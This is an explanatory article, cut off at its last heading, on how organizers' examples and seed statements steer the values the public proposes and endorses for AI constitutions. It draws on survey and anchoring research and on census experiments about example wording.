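# How organizers' examples steer the values people propose and endorse for AI

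## Where do organizers' examples enter when people are asked what AI should value?

Value elicitation means asking people how an AI system should behave. Companies, governments and researchers do this by survey, vote, comparison or discussion, and use the answers to write rules for AI systems or to train them. Whoever designs and runs the exercise is the organizer. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 conversations on the online voting platform Polis, uses "convener" for the same role. Organizers nearly always show participants examples before they answer, such as a sample rule, a list of tasks or a few ready-made replies to compare. Steering is any change those examples cause in what people propose or endorse, whether or not the organizer intended it.

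In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that works on public input into AI, asked about 1,000 American adults to help pick rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants had to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer than 30, before they could add their own. The first participants saw little besides the 21 statements that the research team had written and loaded in advance, such as "The AI should be obedient to the user." The instructions described the rules as "contributed by people like you" and told participants they could add one if they thought a good rule was missing.

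The team had practical reasons for this arrangement. The voting minimum reduced duplicates and nonsense. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company's own account of the project, explains that people in pilots without the 21 statements were often confused and proposed rules that were out of scope. Most people have never written a rule for a chatbot, so they don't know what one covers, how to phrase it or how detailed it should be. For instance, the organizers removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model couldn't report anything, and they reworded "Never sexually harass" as a full sentence about the AI. An example shows people the right scope, format and level of detail faster and better than a paragraph of instructions.

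The example "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" shows a newcomer that a rule is one general sentence about the system's conduct, but it also brings up racism and sexism and takes a position on them. An organizer cannot show what a good answer looks like without giving a particular answer. The improvements that Huang and colleagues suggest for later projects include samples of model behavior, templates and preset categories. Each would probably make the public's answers easier to use, but each would also give the organizer another chance to influence them.

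### How people's answers reach a model

A language model first learns from a vast body of human writing. Developers then train it further, and Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes this stage as choosing which patterns to reinforce and which to set aside. In one common method, the model produces two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. Records of which answer a person or a model judged better are called preference data. The developer typically uses a large number of these records to train a second model to predict which answer people would pick, then adjusts the first model until its answers score well on that prediction. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

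Nobody has to write down a value in that procedure. The values are implicit in the choices, which makes them hard to control or even articulate, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that covers alignment methods. A constitution puts values into words, as a written list of principles that developers use to train or guide a language model. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic developed, a grader model compares answers in place of a person. It receives a request, two possible answers and a principle such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive", and it selects the answer that fits the principle better. This also produces preference data, and the wording of the principle can affect every comparison the grader makes with it.

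The constitution that Anthropic used in 2023 had 58 principles, most of them a sentence long. Its successor, *Claude's Constitution*, is a long description of the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for its model, Claude. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, describes the change as a move from a short list of constraints to a long explanation of why Claude should behave in certain ways. OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company counts public feedback as one way to keep people in control of how AI behaves.

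The usual reason for turning to the public is that developers' own staff have written most of these texts. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a policy memo on the project, says that a small number of developers set the values and the public has little opportunity to weigh in. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* argues that people should have a say in the technology's conduct because it will shape how they work and communicate en masse. Governments that build their own models have a further reason, since *Living constitutions* (2026) argues that a country without a constitution of its own is left, at best, with the norms of the leading commercial providers. Written principles suit public input because a layperson can read a sentence and object to it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) contrasts such principles with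 the opaque choices of crowdworkers.

All of these arguments concern whose values end up in the model, so steering does more damage here than it would in, say, a survey about packaging. If an organizer's examples account for much of what participants say, part of the organizer's own view is reported as the public's.

### Four points of entry

Organizers' examples can appear in the question itself or as seed statements, where members of the public see them when giving their views. They can also appear in annotation guidelines for people whose job is to rate or label, and in few-shot prompts for a language model that does the labeling instead.

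Examples are least conspicuous when they are part of the question itself. Anthropic's instructions in 2023 explained what a chatbot is by naming three ("like ChatGPT, Claude or Google Bard") and by listing things it can do: provide information, write code and essays, and help with scientific research. The list left out companionship and advice on personal troubles, though people might well want rules for both. *Prompt*, a help page from the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, advises organizers to give examples in the description of their topic. It states that the topic and description together set the frame, scope and tone of what participants submit. Even a question with no sample answer can partly set these. According to *AI Risk Prioritization*, in June 2023 another 1,000 Americans completed a sentence for a project that the Collective Intelligence Project ran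 with OpenAI as its audience. The sentence began "When it comes to making AI safe for the public" and continued "I want to make sure", which leads people toward precautions and away from, for instance, usefulness or price.

Organizers' examples enter wiki surveys as seed statements, a few statements added beforehand so that the first participants have something to vote on. In a wiki survey, participants vote on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. Salganik and Levy (2015) proposed the name in *Wiki Surveys*, by analogy with Wikipedia, and wanted the format to reduce how far researchers impose their own knowledge and biases on the data. On their platform, All Our Ideas, participants choose between two statements, while on Polis they see a single statement and agree, disagree or pass. When the New York City Mayor's Office used a wiki survey in 2010 to ask residents how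 to make the city greener, it started with 25 ideas from its earlier outreach, including teaching children about green issues at school. Polis has a form that lets organizers add seeds without voting on them, and Polis' *Seed Comments* recommends seeding both sides of an issue. Some of Anthropic's seeds did this. One put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare, and another put the common good above individual preferences.

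The public may also see a whole draft instead of separate statements. *Living constitutions* proposes a constitution that citizens help revise repeatedly. If the citizens in each round see the current text, the output of one round serves as the example for the next.

An annotation guideline is the instruction sheet for annotators, the people who rate or label material for a dataset. It defines the categories, usually with examples. A guideline on harmful answers might show a reply that explains how to pick a lock and mark it "acceptable". An annotator who later sees a question about hot-wiring a car can reason from that case. Instruction bias refers to patterns in such examples that annotators carry over into the data.

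Some exercises give members of the public a task like an annotator's. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests that the company had selected. Each request came with four ready-made answers, three of which OpenAI had generated to reflect different realistic opinions on how best to respond. Participants ranked the four and explained their choices. They also scored the rubrics (short criteria for judging an answer) that came with the task and wrote their own. OpenAI notes as a limitation that its choice of requests shaped the feedback.

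Organizers' examples can enter last when researchers sort people's answers. Open-ended answers need sorting before anyone can count them, and a large study can produce a great many. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer talked with users in 159 countries. Researchers increasingly use a language model to do the sorting. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) contains a prompt that instructs a model to record, for each survey response and every value on a fixed list, whether the person wants the value, does not want it, has mixed views or does not mention it. A few-shot prompt also shows the model several solved examples before the item it is to label. One example might pair the response "It should admit when it doesn't know" with the label "honesty: wanted". If a researcher filed the same response under "humility", the model would learn a different boundary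 between the two values, and the participants would not know that anyone had drawn that boundary.

### Proposing, endorsing and two kinds of effect

Proposing a value means thinking of one and putting it into words, while endorsing one means voting on, ranking or rating a value that is already worded, so examples may affect the two differently. Far more people endorse than propose. Across all Polis conversations, The Computational Democracy Project has seen roughly ten voters for every participant who writes a statement. The options on a wiki survey thus usually come from the organizer and a minority of participants, while everyone judges them.

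An organizer's example steers the result directly when participants vote on it and it ends up in the result. One of Anthropic's 21 seeds was "The AI should not be threatening or aggressive." The team took the idea from the company's existing constitution, which says "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive." Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints that constitution next to the one produced by the public exercise, which contains the same principle word for word. The public's endorsement was real, since participants could have voted the principle down. But they did not have to propose it, and a reader of the finished list cannot tell it apart from principles that participants thought of themselves.

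The indirect effect is a change in what participants themselves write, rate or choose. Suppose the woman on Anthropic's page came with a thought about loneliness. After reading 21 general rules, many of them about harm, fairness and rights, she might write a 22nd in the same style, decide that her thought isn't the kind of thing the researchers want, or be reminded of something she cares about more. Her statement would still be her own in each case, but it would differ from what she would have written on a blank page. Anchoring, strictly defined, is the pull of a judgment toward a value the person considered beforehand. It is only one of several ways an example can change an answer, though people often use the word for all of them.

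An organizer's example can have a direct effect only if participants can select it, as with a seed, a ready-made answer or a rubric supplied with the task. When participants rank four prepared answers, a direct effect is unavoidable because one of the four has to win, and participants can introduce other ideas only in their written explanations and their own rubrics. Participants can't select examples that appear in the wording of a question, in a guideline or in a few-shot prompt, so these can have only an indirect effect.

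Anyone with the list of seeds and the final document can look for a direct effect by comparing them. An indirect effect can't be found this way, because nobody knows what the same person would have written after seeing other examples or none. To estimate that effect, researchers need comparable groups that saw different things. The standard design is the split-ballot experiment, in which they randomly give respondents different versions of a question. An organizer who runs an exercise once, with a single set of examples, can count the seeds that appear in the final document but can't measure how the seeds changed the rest of it.

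## How can an example change an answer?

Suppose an organizer asks people to propose rules for a chatbot and first shows them a sample: "The AI should keep users' personal information private." More people then write about privacy than would have otherwise. Some may have learned from the sample what a rule looks like. Others may have guessed that the organizer cares about privacy, or still had the word in mind when they wrote. The remedy depends on the reason. An organizer can correct a wrong guess with a line in the instructions, but that line won't help someone who can't think of anything else.

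### Anchoring

The classic experiments on anchoring concern numbers. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes one in which participants estimated quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The experimenters first spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. They then asked whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, and what the participants thought it was. The median estimate was 25 in the group given 10 and 45 in the group given 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

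Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the number in front of them, move toward a more plausible one and stop too soon. They found a similar pattern when people produced the starting point themselves. High school students had five seconds to estimate either 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the same product written from 1 up to 8. The first few multiplications give a larger number in the descending version, and its median guess was higher, at 2,250 compared with 512 for the ascending version. Both were far below the correct answer of 40,320.

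In *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), Strack and Mussweiler proposed selective accessibility instead. To judge whether the Mississippi is longer than 3,000 miles, a person imagines a river that long and recalls facts that fit, such as the north-south distance across the United States. Those facts are still in mind when the person estimates the river's length. Strack and Mussweiler asked 32 students pairs of questions about landmarks, for instance whether the Brandenburg Gate is taller or shorter than 150 meters (or 25 meters, for the low anchor) and then how tall it is. When both questions were about the same dimension, estimates averaged 1.20 standard deviations above the mean after a high anchor and 0.55 below it after a low one. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers usually spread.) When one question was about height and the other about width, the averages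 were 0.20 and 0.44 below the mean, so the anchor had made little difference. If the number alone were responsible, changing the dimension shouldn't have mattered.

The effect has held up much better than either explanation. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, repeated four anchoring questions, including one about the population of Chicago, with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. Estimates after high and low anchors differed by 1.17 to 2.42 standard deviations, and the difference was statistically significant in every sample. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which pools 2,601 results, puts the average effect at about 0.83 standard deviations. It also reports smaller or no effects when the anchor is random, seen only in passing or on a different dimension. An earlier version, *50 Years of Anchoring*, reports that knowledge of the subject weakens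 the effect.

*Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory of anchoring* (Harris, Blower and colleagues, 2019) tested one explanation for anchoring, selective accessibility, and found no evidence for it in five experiments. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested another, that people move away from an anchor step by step. If they do, people with less time should end up closer to the anchor, but time pressure made no difference in any of the four studies, which had 898 participants in total. In one of the four, participants chose between two numbers instead of typing their own, and the anchoring effect disappeared. That study had only 60 participants, but it is a reason for caution about applying anchoring findings to votes, which are also choices among a few options.

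A sample principle usually contains no number. Calling its effect anchoring assumes that values lie on something like a scale, for example from lenient to strict, and that a strict sample pulls answers toward the strict end. That may well be true, but it goes beyond the evidence, which is about numbers. Anchoring in the strict sense is a concern when the exercise asks for a number, such as an importance rating from 0 to 100 or a minimum age for using a companion chatbot. A number in the example should then pull answers toward itself, but we can't infer from this which values people will think of.

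The closest test of whether anchoring changes what people propose found no effect. In *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* (2021), Bahník had people compare something with an anchor value and then name another member of the same category, as one might name another river after answering a question about the Mississippi. The anchor did not lead people to name members closer to its value. A number can apparently shift an estimate without changing which examples come to mind.

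Examples can also push judgments away from themselves, which psychologists call a contrast effect. In *Survey Questionnaire Construction*, Martin (2006) imagines respondents rating the moral qualities of a list of public figures. Adding Mother Teresa would probably lower everyone else's ratings, because respondents would stretch the scale to fit her. Similarly, a seed such as "The AI should report every conversation to the police" might make a rule about reporting credible threats look moderate and win it votes, whereas anchoring would make voters more accepting of surveillance generally. Strack and Mussweiler found a contrast effect when the comparison question and the estimate were about sufficiently different things. The effect of an extreme seed is therefore hard to predict, because it depends largely on whether voters see the next statement as more of the same or as an alternative.

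### Clarification

Some people have a view but don't know what form to give it, like those in Anthropic's pilots who proposed rules that were out of scope. An example shows them what form to use. If that is all it does, proposals should become easier to use and more alike in format, while their subjects stay the same. Replacing the privacy example with one about honesty, for instance, would not change how many rules people propose about privacy. Votes should hardly change, since the statements people vote on are already in the right form, though fewer people might choose "pass" because they are confused.

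Clarification is more of a concern when the wording is unclear. Martin notes that many people answer a question about something unfamiliar by working out a plausible meaning from the wording and context. Respondents were more likely to support an obscure "monetary control bill" when questions about inflation came first, presumably because they thought the bill was meant to reduce inflation. "The AI should be fair" is vague in a similar way. Voters may read it as a rule about race after a seed about racism, or as a rule about access after a seed about subscription prices. Their votes could change even if their values didn't. This effect should be largest for vague statements and close to zero for precise ones.

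### Guessing what the organizer wants

The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as a cooperative activity in which people expect each other to contribute what its purpose requires. The maxims he thinks people normally follow include being relevant and giving as much information as the purpose requires, but no more. Someone who needs four screws to mend a car expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) gives the example of someone who asks how a friend is getting on in a new job at a bank and is told that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The listener will naturally wonder why the speaker brought up prison.

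Participants bring these expectations to research. In *Judgement in a Social Context*, Schwarz (1993) argues that they treat everything a researcher presents as relevant to their task. They rely on this assumption even more than they would in ordinary conversation, because a standardized questionnaire gives them little chance to ask what something means. A person alone at a screen, reading sample rules about privacy, has nobody to ask and may reasonably conclude that the organizer chose the topic for a reason. She may then write about privacy or something close to it, and keep an unrelated thought about loneliness to herself.

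The maxim about quantity can have the opposite result. Martin infers from Grice that respondents leave out what they think the interviewer already knows and avoid repeating themselves. People who have just rated their marriage may take a question about their life as a whole to mean everything apart from the marriage. Likewise, a participant who cares most about privacy may see the sample, decide that the organizer has already covered privacy, and propose a rule about something else. An organizer who counted proposals would then underestimate how much people care about privacy.

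Whether people stay near a sample or move on from it probably depends on what they take it to be. They have a reason to stay near it if it looks like an illustration of the topic, and a reason to propose something else if it looks like an entry on a list. Seeds in a wiki survey are entries on a list, so I expect people to leave out a seeded idea more often than one given as a sample in the instructions.

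Leaving out answers to avoid repeating the examples shouldn't affect votes, because agreeing with a listed statement doesn't repeat it. Relevance still can, because voters may assume that the organizer thinks the seed statements are worth having. According to Martin, respondents who are offered ready-made answers tend to assume that at least one is right and rarely volunteer another.

Telling participants that a computer drew the samples at random is one way to detect this kind of guessing. A random sample carries no hint about what the organizer wants, so it should have less influence. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports weaker effects for random numbers, which fits this idea and suggests that part of numerical anchoring may come from people taking a hint. Hints are unlikely to explain all of it, because anchoring still occurred when Tversky and Kahneman's participants watched the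 wheel spin and when Strack and Mussweiler told theirs that the values were random.

### What comes to mind

Examples can make it harder for people to think of other values to propose, even when they aren't trying to guess what the organizers want. Memory researchers have studied one form of this interference, called part-set cueing, since the late 1960s. In the standard experiment, participants study a list of words and later try to recall it. Those who are given part of the list as a reminder typically recall fewer of the remaining words than those who are given nothing. Researchers have found the same effect with things people already knew before the experiment, such as the names of US states.

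There are several explanations. The words on the reminder may become so prominent that a person keeps recalling them and misses the others (competition). The reminder might also upset the order in which she would have gone through the list (disruption). Or reading some words may actively suppress the rest (inhibition). If disruption is the cause, the missing words should come back once the experimenter takes the reminder away, but if inhibition is the cause, they should take longer to return.

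Reminders can also help recall. If the list contained animals, tools and fruit, the word "horse" may remind someone who had forgotten the animals that they were on it, even as it makes "goat" harder to recall. For rules about AI, this suggests that one example from each of many themes would widen the range of proposals, while several examples from a single theme would make other rules in that theme harder to recall. The analogy is imperfect because people often form an opinion about chatbots on the spot instead of retrieving one from a fixed list. Examples should barely change votes, because voters read each statement and don't have to recall it.

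Fixation means copying features of an example into one's own idea, including features that don't matter. Psychologists have studied it mostly in design tasks, where people copy even the flaws of a sample design. The privacy sample concerns individual users, imposes a duty and allows no exceptions. A fixated participant might write "The AI should keep users' passwords safe", which shares all three features. Part-set cueing would have the opposite effect, making a value this similar to the sample less likely.

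Fixation can resemble clarification because both make proposals look like the sample. An organizer can tell them apart by including a pointless detail in the sample, such as a reference to weekdays. People who are only learning the format have no reason to copy that detail. The organizer can also distinguish fixation from a wish to please by asking participants to avoid the sample's subject. Someone who was trying to please the organizer will comply, while a fixated person may keep returning to it. Fixation has no obvious effect on votes, though a statement that resembles the sample may look more like a proper rule.

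### What other people think, and the habit of agreeing

Examples can also suggest what is normal. Klein and colleagues repeated an experiment in which participants reported how much television they watched each day on one of two scales. The low scale ran from half an hour or less to more than two and a half hours. The high scale ran from two and a half hours or less to more than four and a half. More people reported watching over two and a half hours on the high scale, an effect of 0.49 standard deviations. Participants seem to have used the scale as a guide to how much people usually watch. Similarly, if most seeds in a list are about harm and none is about companionship, participants may infer that people normally worry about harm.

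People's agreement with a statement can also depend on who they think said it. In another experiment that Klein and colleagues repeated, participants agreed more with a quotation in praise of "a little rebellion" when they thought it came from George Washington than when they thought it came from Osama bin Laden. The average effect was 0.32 standard deviations, although it was significant in only about half of the samples. Anthropic's instructions in 2023 described the rules as "contributed by people like you", but the first participants were mostly reading the research team's seeds. Some of them may have voted for a seed partly because they believed their peers had proposed it.

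The evidence for such influence has gaps. *Anchoring in Payment* covers sixteen field studies of "pay what you want" sales, with 21,997 observations. Anchors changed what people paid, but information about what others do or approve of did not strengthen the effect. An earlier experiment had suggested that photographs containing an American flag made Americans' political views more conservative. Klein and colleagues did not find this effect, so a passing cue is evidently not enough to change what people endorse.

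Agreement bias is simpler. Questions that ask people to agree or disagree encourage agreement whatever the content, especially among less educated respondents, and Martin suggests that this may be because such questions state only one side. Polis asks for this kind of vote, whereas the paired choices on All Our Ideas don't let people agree with everything. On Polis, the bias should raise support for all listed statements, including those that participants wrote, which gives listed values an advantage over values that nobody listed. An organizer's seeds always get this advantage because they are certain to be listed. To check for the bias, an organizer can show a statement to one random group and its opposite to another. If 70% of one group agree that the AI should always obey the user and 60% of the other agree that it should sometimes refuse, some people would have agreed with either statement.

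### Telling the mechanisms apart

Because several mechanisms predict opposite results, an unchanged total proves little. Suppose that 100 people see the privacy sample. Ten add a rule about privacy because they think the organizer wants one, and ten others leave theirs out because the organizer already has one. The number of privacy rules is the same as without the sample, yet 20 people have answered differently. An organizer would have to vary the instructions as well as the sample to notice. For the privacy sample, the mechanisms lead to these predictions:

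| Mechanism | Change in proposals | Change in endorsements | Observation that would tell it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring (strict sense) | Any numbers in them move toward a number in the sample | Numerical ratings move toward that number | A different number shifts answers on the same dimension, but not on others |
| Contrast | None predicted | Moderate rules gain support after an extreme sample | Ratings move away from the sample |
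| Clarification | More usable rules in the same format, on the same subjects as before | Little, except for vague statements | A sample on another subject works equally well |
| Guessing what the organizer wants | More rules about privacy | More support for the sample and similar rules | The effect shrinks if a computer drew the sample at random |
| Avoiding repetition | Fewer rules about privacy | None | Privacy rules return when the organizer says that repeats are welcome |
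| Part-set cueing | Fewer close relatives of the sample, but sometimes a forgotten theme returns | Almost none | Relatives stay missing even when repeats are welcome |
| Fixation | More near-copies | Little | People copy pointless details, even when asked to avoid the sample's subject |
| Perceived norms | More rules of the kind that seems common | More support for views that seem common | The effect changes with what people believe about who wrote the sample |
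| Agreement bias | None | More support for every listed statement | Many people agree with a statement and comparable people agree with its opposite |

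## What do examples do in survey questions?

Most split-ballot experiments on examples concern facts, such as what people eat or where their families came from. The results are mixed. Sometimes an example reminds people of something they would have left out, sometimes it shows them what kind of answer the researcher wants, and sometimes they just repeat it.

### Reminders

In one experiment in *The Effects of Providing Examples in Survey Questions*, Tourangeau, Conrad and colleagues (2014) found that people reported eating more when the examples were foods that people eat often than when they were foods that people eat rarely. Atypical examples changed the answers more than typical ones did, probably because people think of the typical foods anyway. For example, someone asked about poultry will probably think of chicken unprompted, but mentioning duck may remind her of a dinner she had forgotten.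 By this reasoning, an example should increase the reported amount most when it is something people eat often but don't readily place in the category, such as the cheese on a pizza when the question is about dairy.

Another experiment compared open questions, which people answer in their own words, with closed questions, which list the possible answers. People answering open questions tended to leave out foods that others reported when they saw a list, but they did this less with foods that the open question gave as examples. Tourangeau and colleagues conclude that people judge their diet from a limited set of foods, and that examples affect which foods are in the set and how many there are.

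They also think examples make answers more accurate by reminding people of foods they had forgotten or weren't sure they should count. That is plausible, but a higher total doesn't prove it. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, explain that many researchers who compare versions of a question have no outside record to check the answers against, so they assume that people underreport and prefer the version that produces the highest figure. Reminders can also lead people to include things that happened before the period in question, so part of an increase may come from new errors.

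Examples have also led people to report more. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Aizpurua, Bottoni and Fitzgerald, 2022) summarizes an experiment by Metzler, Kunz and Fuchs in which applicants to German universities answered four questions with or without a wide range of examples. Those who saw the examples reported more physical symptoms, more sources of information about college and more difficulties they expected there.

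Examples don't always increase the number of answers people give, however. Aizpurua, Park and colleagues (2020), in *I Say, They Say*, asked people in a statewide American telephone survey (1,761 respondents) what else they were doing during the interview. One random group heard the examples "watching TV or watching kids", a second heard "walking or talking with someone else", and a third heard none. The examples made no difference to how many activities people named, but people were more likely to name the activities they had heard as examples. Those who heard no examples more often named something else. Survey researchers use the term "focusing" for this effect, in which the examples gain mentions and other answers lose them, so the answers can change even when the total doesn't.

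Forgetting can't explain much of this result, since people were describing what they were doing at that moment. They may have settled for the first answer that fitted, which survey researchers call satisficing. This is common when a question takes more effort than people want to give. Similarly, ICF (2017), an American consulting firm, found in six long interviews about food questions that people kept so closely to the examples that they sometimes left out foods they should have reported.

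Examples add answers in some surveys and only redirect them in others, and a field experiment reported in *Using examples to increase recall in self-administered questionnaires* suggests why. The researchers expected examples to improve recall when they pointed to kinds of events that people easily overlook, but thought they might reduce it when they pointed to kinds that come to mind anyway. The answers from 2,137 adults on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes, were generally consistent with these predictions. An obvious example can therefore be worse than none, because it adds little and may keep people from giving other answers.

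### Showing what kind of answer to give

Examples can also make answers more usable without drawing people toward the examples. The best evidence comes from the US census question on Hispanic origin, which has boxes for Mexican, Puerto Rican and Cuban, and a space where people of other Hispanic origins can write in their group. The Census Bureau wanted specific answers, such as "Dominican", but many people just wrote "Hispanic" or "Latino".

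In 2003 the Census Bureau mailed different versions of the form to about 160,000 households, and about 67% replied. Martin, Sheppard and colleagues (2007), in *Results of the 2003 National Census Test of Race and Hispanic Questions*, compared three versions that had examples with three otherwise identical versions without them. The share of Hispanic respondents who gave only a general answer was 9.5% without examples and 6.9% with them. Among Asian and Pacific Islander respondents, it was 3.0% without examples and 1.5% with them. The share of Asian and Pacific Islander respondents who named one of the example groups, which included Hmong, Thai and Tongan, was 6.3% without examples and 6.8% with them. That difference could easily be chance, so these respondents did not simply copy the examples.

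The examples had a small drawback, as slightly more non-Hispanic people skipped the question on race (1.9% compared with 1.6%). They also reduced general answers less than rewording the question did. When the Bureau reworded the question on Hispanic origin, mainly by adding the word "origin", general answers fell from 18.1% to 9.6% without any examples.

An experiment during the 2000 census had pointed the same way. Martin (2006), in *The Effects of Questionnaire Design on Reporting of Detailed Hispanic Groups*, compared the new form, which had no examples, with a 1990-style form that had six. More Hispanic respondents named one of the six groups on the form with examples (11.2% compared with 6.4%). More also named a group that neither form mentioned (8.7% compared with 4.2%), a share that should have fallen if the examples had crowded out other answers. Most of the increase in the six groups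 came from "Spaniard", which rose from 0.3% to 3.3%. Some people who would otherwise have written "Spanish" may have borrowed the word from the form. Because the two forms also differed in wording, layout and question order, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the examples.

Changing the examples had a much less welcome result in another census question, which asked about ancestry. In 1980, "English" came first among the examples. The Bureau dropped it from the list in 1990, and about 17 million fewer people reported English ancestry. Many more reported German, Cajun or French-Canadian ancestry, which the new list had added or made more prominent. This compares two censuses and is not a randomized experiment, but it's hard to see how the population's actual ancestry could have changed so much in ten years.

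Martin's explanation for the contrast is that most Hispanic people have only one group to report and will remember it without a reminder, so they just need to know that the Bureau wants the specific group. But most Americans could truthfully name many ancestries, so the examples affect which ones they think of and write down.

Tourangeau, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Examples in Open-Ended Survey Questions*, designed three experiments to distinguish between learning from an example and repeating it. The first used a question on ethnicity to test whether people learn from examples that borderline answers are acceptable. The second, also on ethnicity, and the third, on wine, tested whether people use the examples' features as a guide to what they should answer. All three also tested for focusing. Aizpurua, Bottoni and Fitzgerald reviewed this work together with the food and telephone experiments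 and concluded that people are generally more likely to give an answer if they have seen it as an example. The 2003 census test is something of an exception, perhaps because few people who saw "Hmong" or "Tongan" on the form could truthfully give it as their answer.

Open questions often need some explanation. In *How Do People Interpret Open-Ended Categorical Questions?* (2001), Fricker and Dashen report two studies in which people misread category titles in systematic ways. People were most likely to include the wrong things when they defined a category by its purpose, as someone might count a sun hat as gardening equipment. Fricker and Dashen recommend extra instructions. Examples are one way to provide these, but they don't always work. In a telephone survey by Olson and colleagues, which Aizpurua, Bottoni and Fitzgerald also review, people asked for clarification just as often when a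 question had examples, and they gave more answers that the researchers couldn't classify.

### Confidence in social media

Aizpurua, Bottoni and Fitzgerald analyzed an experiment that, unusually, tested examples in a question about an attitude. In 2017, members of a web panel in Estonia (730 people), Great Britain (685) and Slovenia (529) rated their confidence in social media. A random half saw the words "like Facebook and Twitter" after "social media". In this group, 28.7% had no confidence at all, compared with 23.7% of those who saw no examples, and 14.3% had "quite a lot" or "a great deal", compared with 21.0%. The effect was statistically significant but small, at 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

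Slovenia accounted for most of the difference, while the two groups gave very similar answers in Great Britain and Estonia. Slovenia also had the lowest social media use at the time (45% of people had used it in the previous year, compared with 60% in Estonia and 71% in the United Kingdom). The examples made no difference to university-educated people, but people with less education had lower confidence when they saw them. People who know less about a subject may depend more on examples to understand what it covers. If so, examples should matter more for rules about AI, which few people have had reason to think about. But three countries are too few to separate the effect of familiarity from that of language or other differences between the countries.

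It isn't clear how the examples lowered confidence. Right after the question, people saw a list of 15 platforms and said which ones they had considered. Both groups picked between four and five on average, and they picked Facebook and Twitter equally often. Only Snapchat and "other" differed significantly, with fewer people picking them after seeing the examples. Aizpurua and colleagues found no support for focusing, and two differences out of 15 are weak evidence for it. But the test could easily have missed focusing, because the list named the platforms to everyone. Someone who had thought only of Facebook could see YouTube there and say they had considered it too. Facebook and Twitter were also such typical examples that most people would have thought of them anyway.

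These examples described what people were judging. They weren't possible answers, so their closest counterpart in Anthropic's 2023 exercise is the mention of ChatGPT, Claude and Google Bard in the instructions, not the 21 seeds.

### What people want from a job

The closest survey evidence on eliciting values comes from an experiment that Schuman and Presser published in 1979. Interviewers asked people what they would most prefer in a job. One group answered in their own words, while the other chose from five answers on a card. Kalton and Schuman give the results:

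| Most preferred in a job | Chosen from the card | In people's own words |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 12.4% | Almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | Almost the same |
| Short hours, lots of free time | 3.0% | Somewhat lower |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| Important work and a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% (as "stimulating work") |
| Satisfaction, liking the job | Not on the card | 17.0% |
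| Pleasant or enjoyable work | Not on the card | 15.4% |
| Good working conditions | Not on the card | 14.9% |

Only 1% of respondents with the card gave an answer outside its five options, compared with nearly 60% of those without it. The three most common of these other answers came from 47.3% of the group without the card, and a researcher who had used only the card would have missed them. The card also made advancement look like a major concern, though hardly anyone mentioned it unprompted.

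Some of the gap comes from how the answers were sorted rather than from people's values. A person who told the interviewer "satisfaction" might well have picked "a feeling of accomplishment" from the card. But sorting can't explain the result for advancement, because an open answer about promotion is easy to recognize.

Schuman and Presser wondered whether their list had been a poor one, so they made a new one from the answers people had given in their own words and ran the comparison twice more. The new list still covered only 58% of the open answers, and support for the categories that both versions shared again differed between them. An organizer who draws up a list of answers from an open-question pilot can therefore still leave out much of what people would say.

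The card also changed which groups seemed to disagree. In the first experiment, men valued pay and advancement more than women did when they chose from the card, but not when they used their own words. In the two later experiments, people with more education were less likely to choose security from the list, but the open answers showed no clear pattern. These results are evidence against relying on what researchers often assume, that a question's wording shifts everyone's answers about equally and so leaves comparisons between groups sound.

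Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, later found much the same pattern when it asked voters after the 2008 presidential election which issue had mattered most to them. Of those who heard a list of five issues, 58% chose the economy, but only 35% of those who had to name an issue themselves did. Just 8% of the first group gave an answer that wasn't on the list, compared with 43% of the second. The most popular answer may stay the same across formats even when its share changes. Napolitan News (2026), which reports on American polls, finds that economic issues consistently come first whether voters pick from a list or answer in their own words, though it compares separate polls rather than randomly assigned groups.

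Open answers can also misrepresent people's values. People leave things out of them, as the food experiments found, and someone may care about promotion without thinking of it on the spot. Kalton and Schuman mention indirect evidence that a well-made closed question sometimes gets more valid answers than an open one. Open questions also take more effort, and *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) notes that people may give irrelevant answers or none when there is no interviewer to explain the question. Anthropic's pilots without seeds had this problem.

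Asking both kinds of question doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the first can affect answers to the second. *Open vs Closed-ended questions in attitudinal surveys* (2022), a study of attitudes to self-driving cars, cites earlier work by the same team in which people answered closed questions differently if they had answered open ones first. If an organizer asks people for their own rules before showing them any seeds, the seeds can't influence those proposals, but writing the proposals may change how people then vote.

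### From food to values

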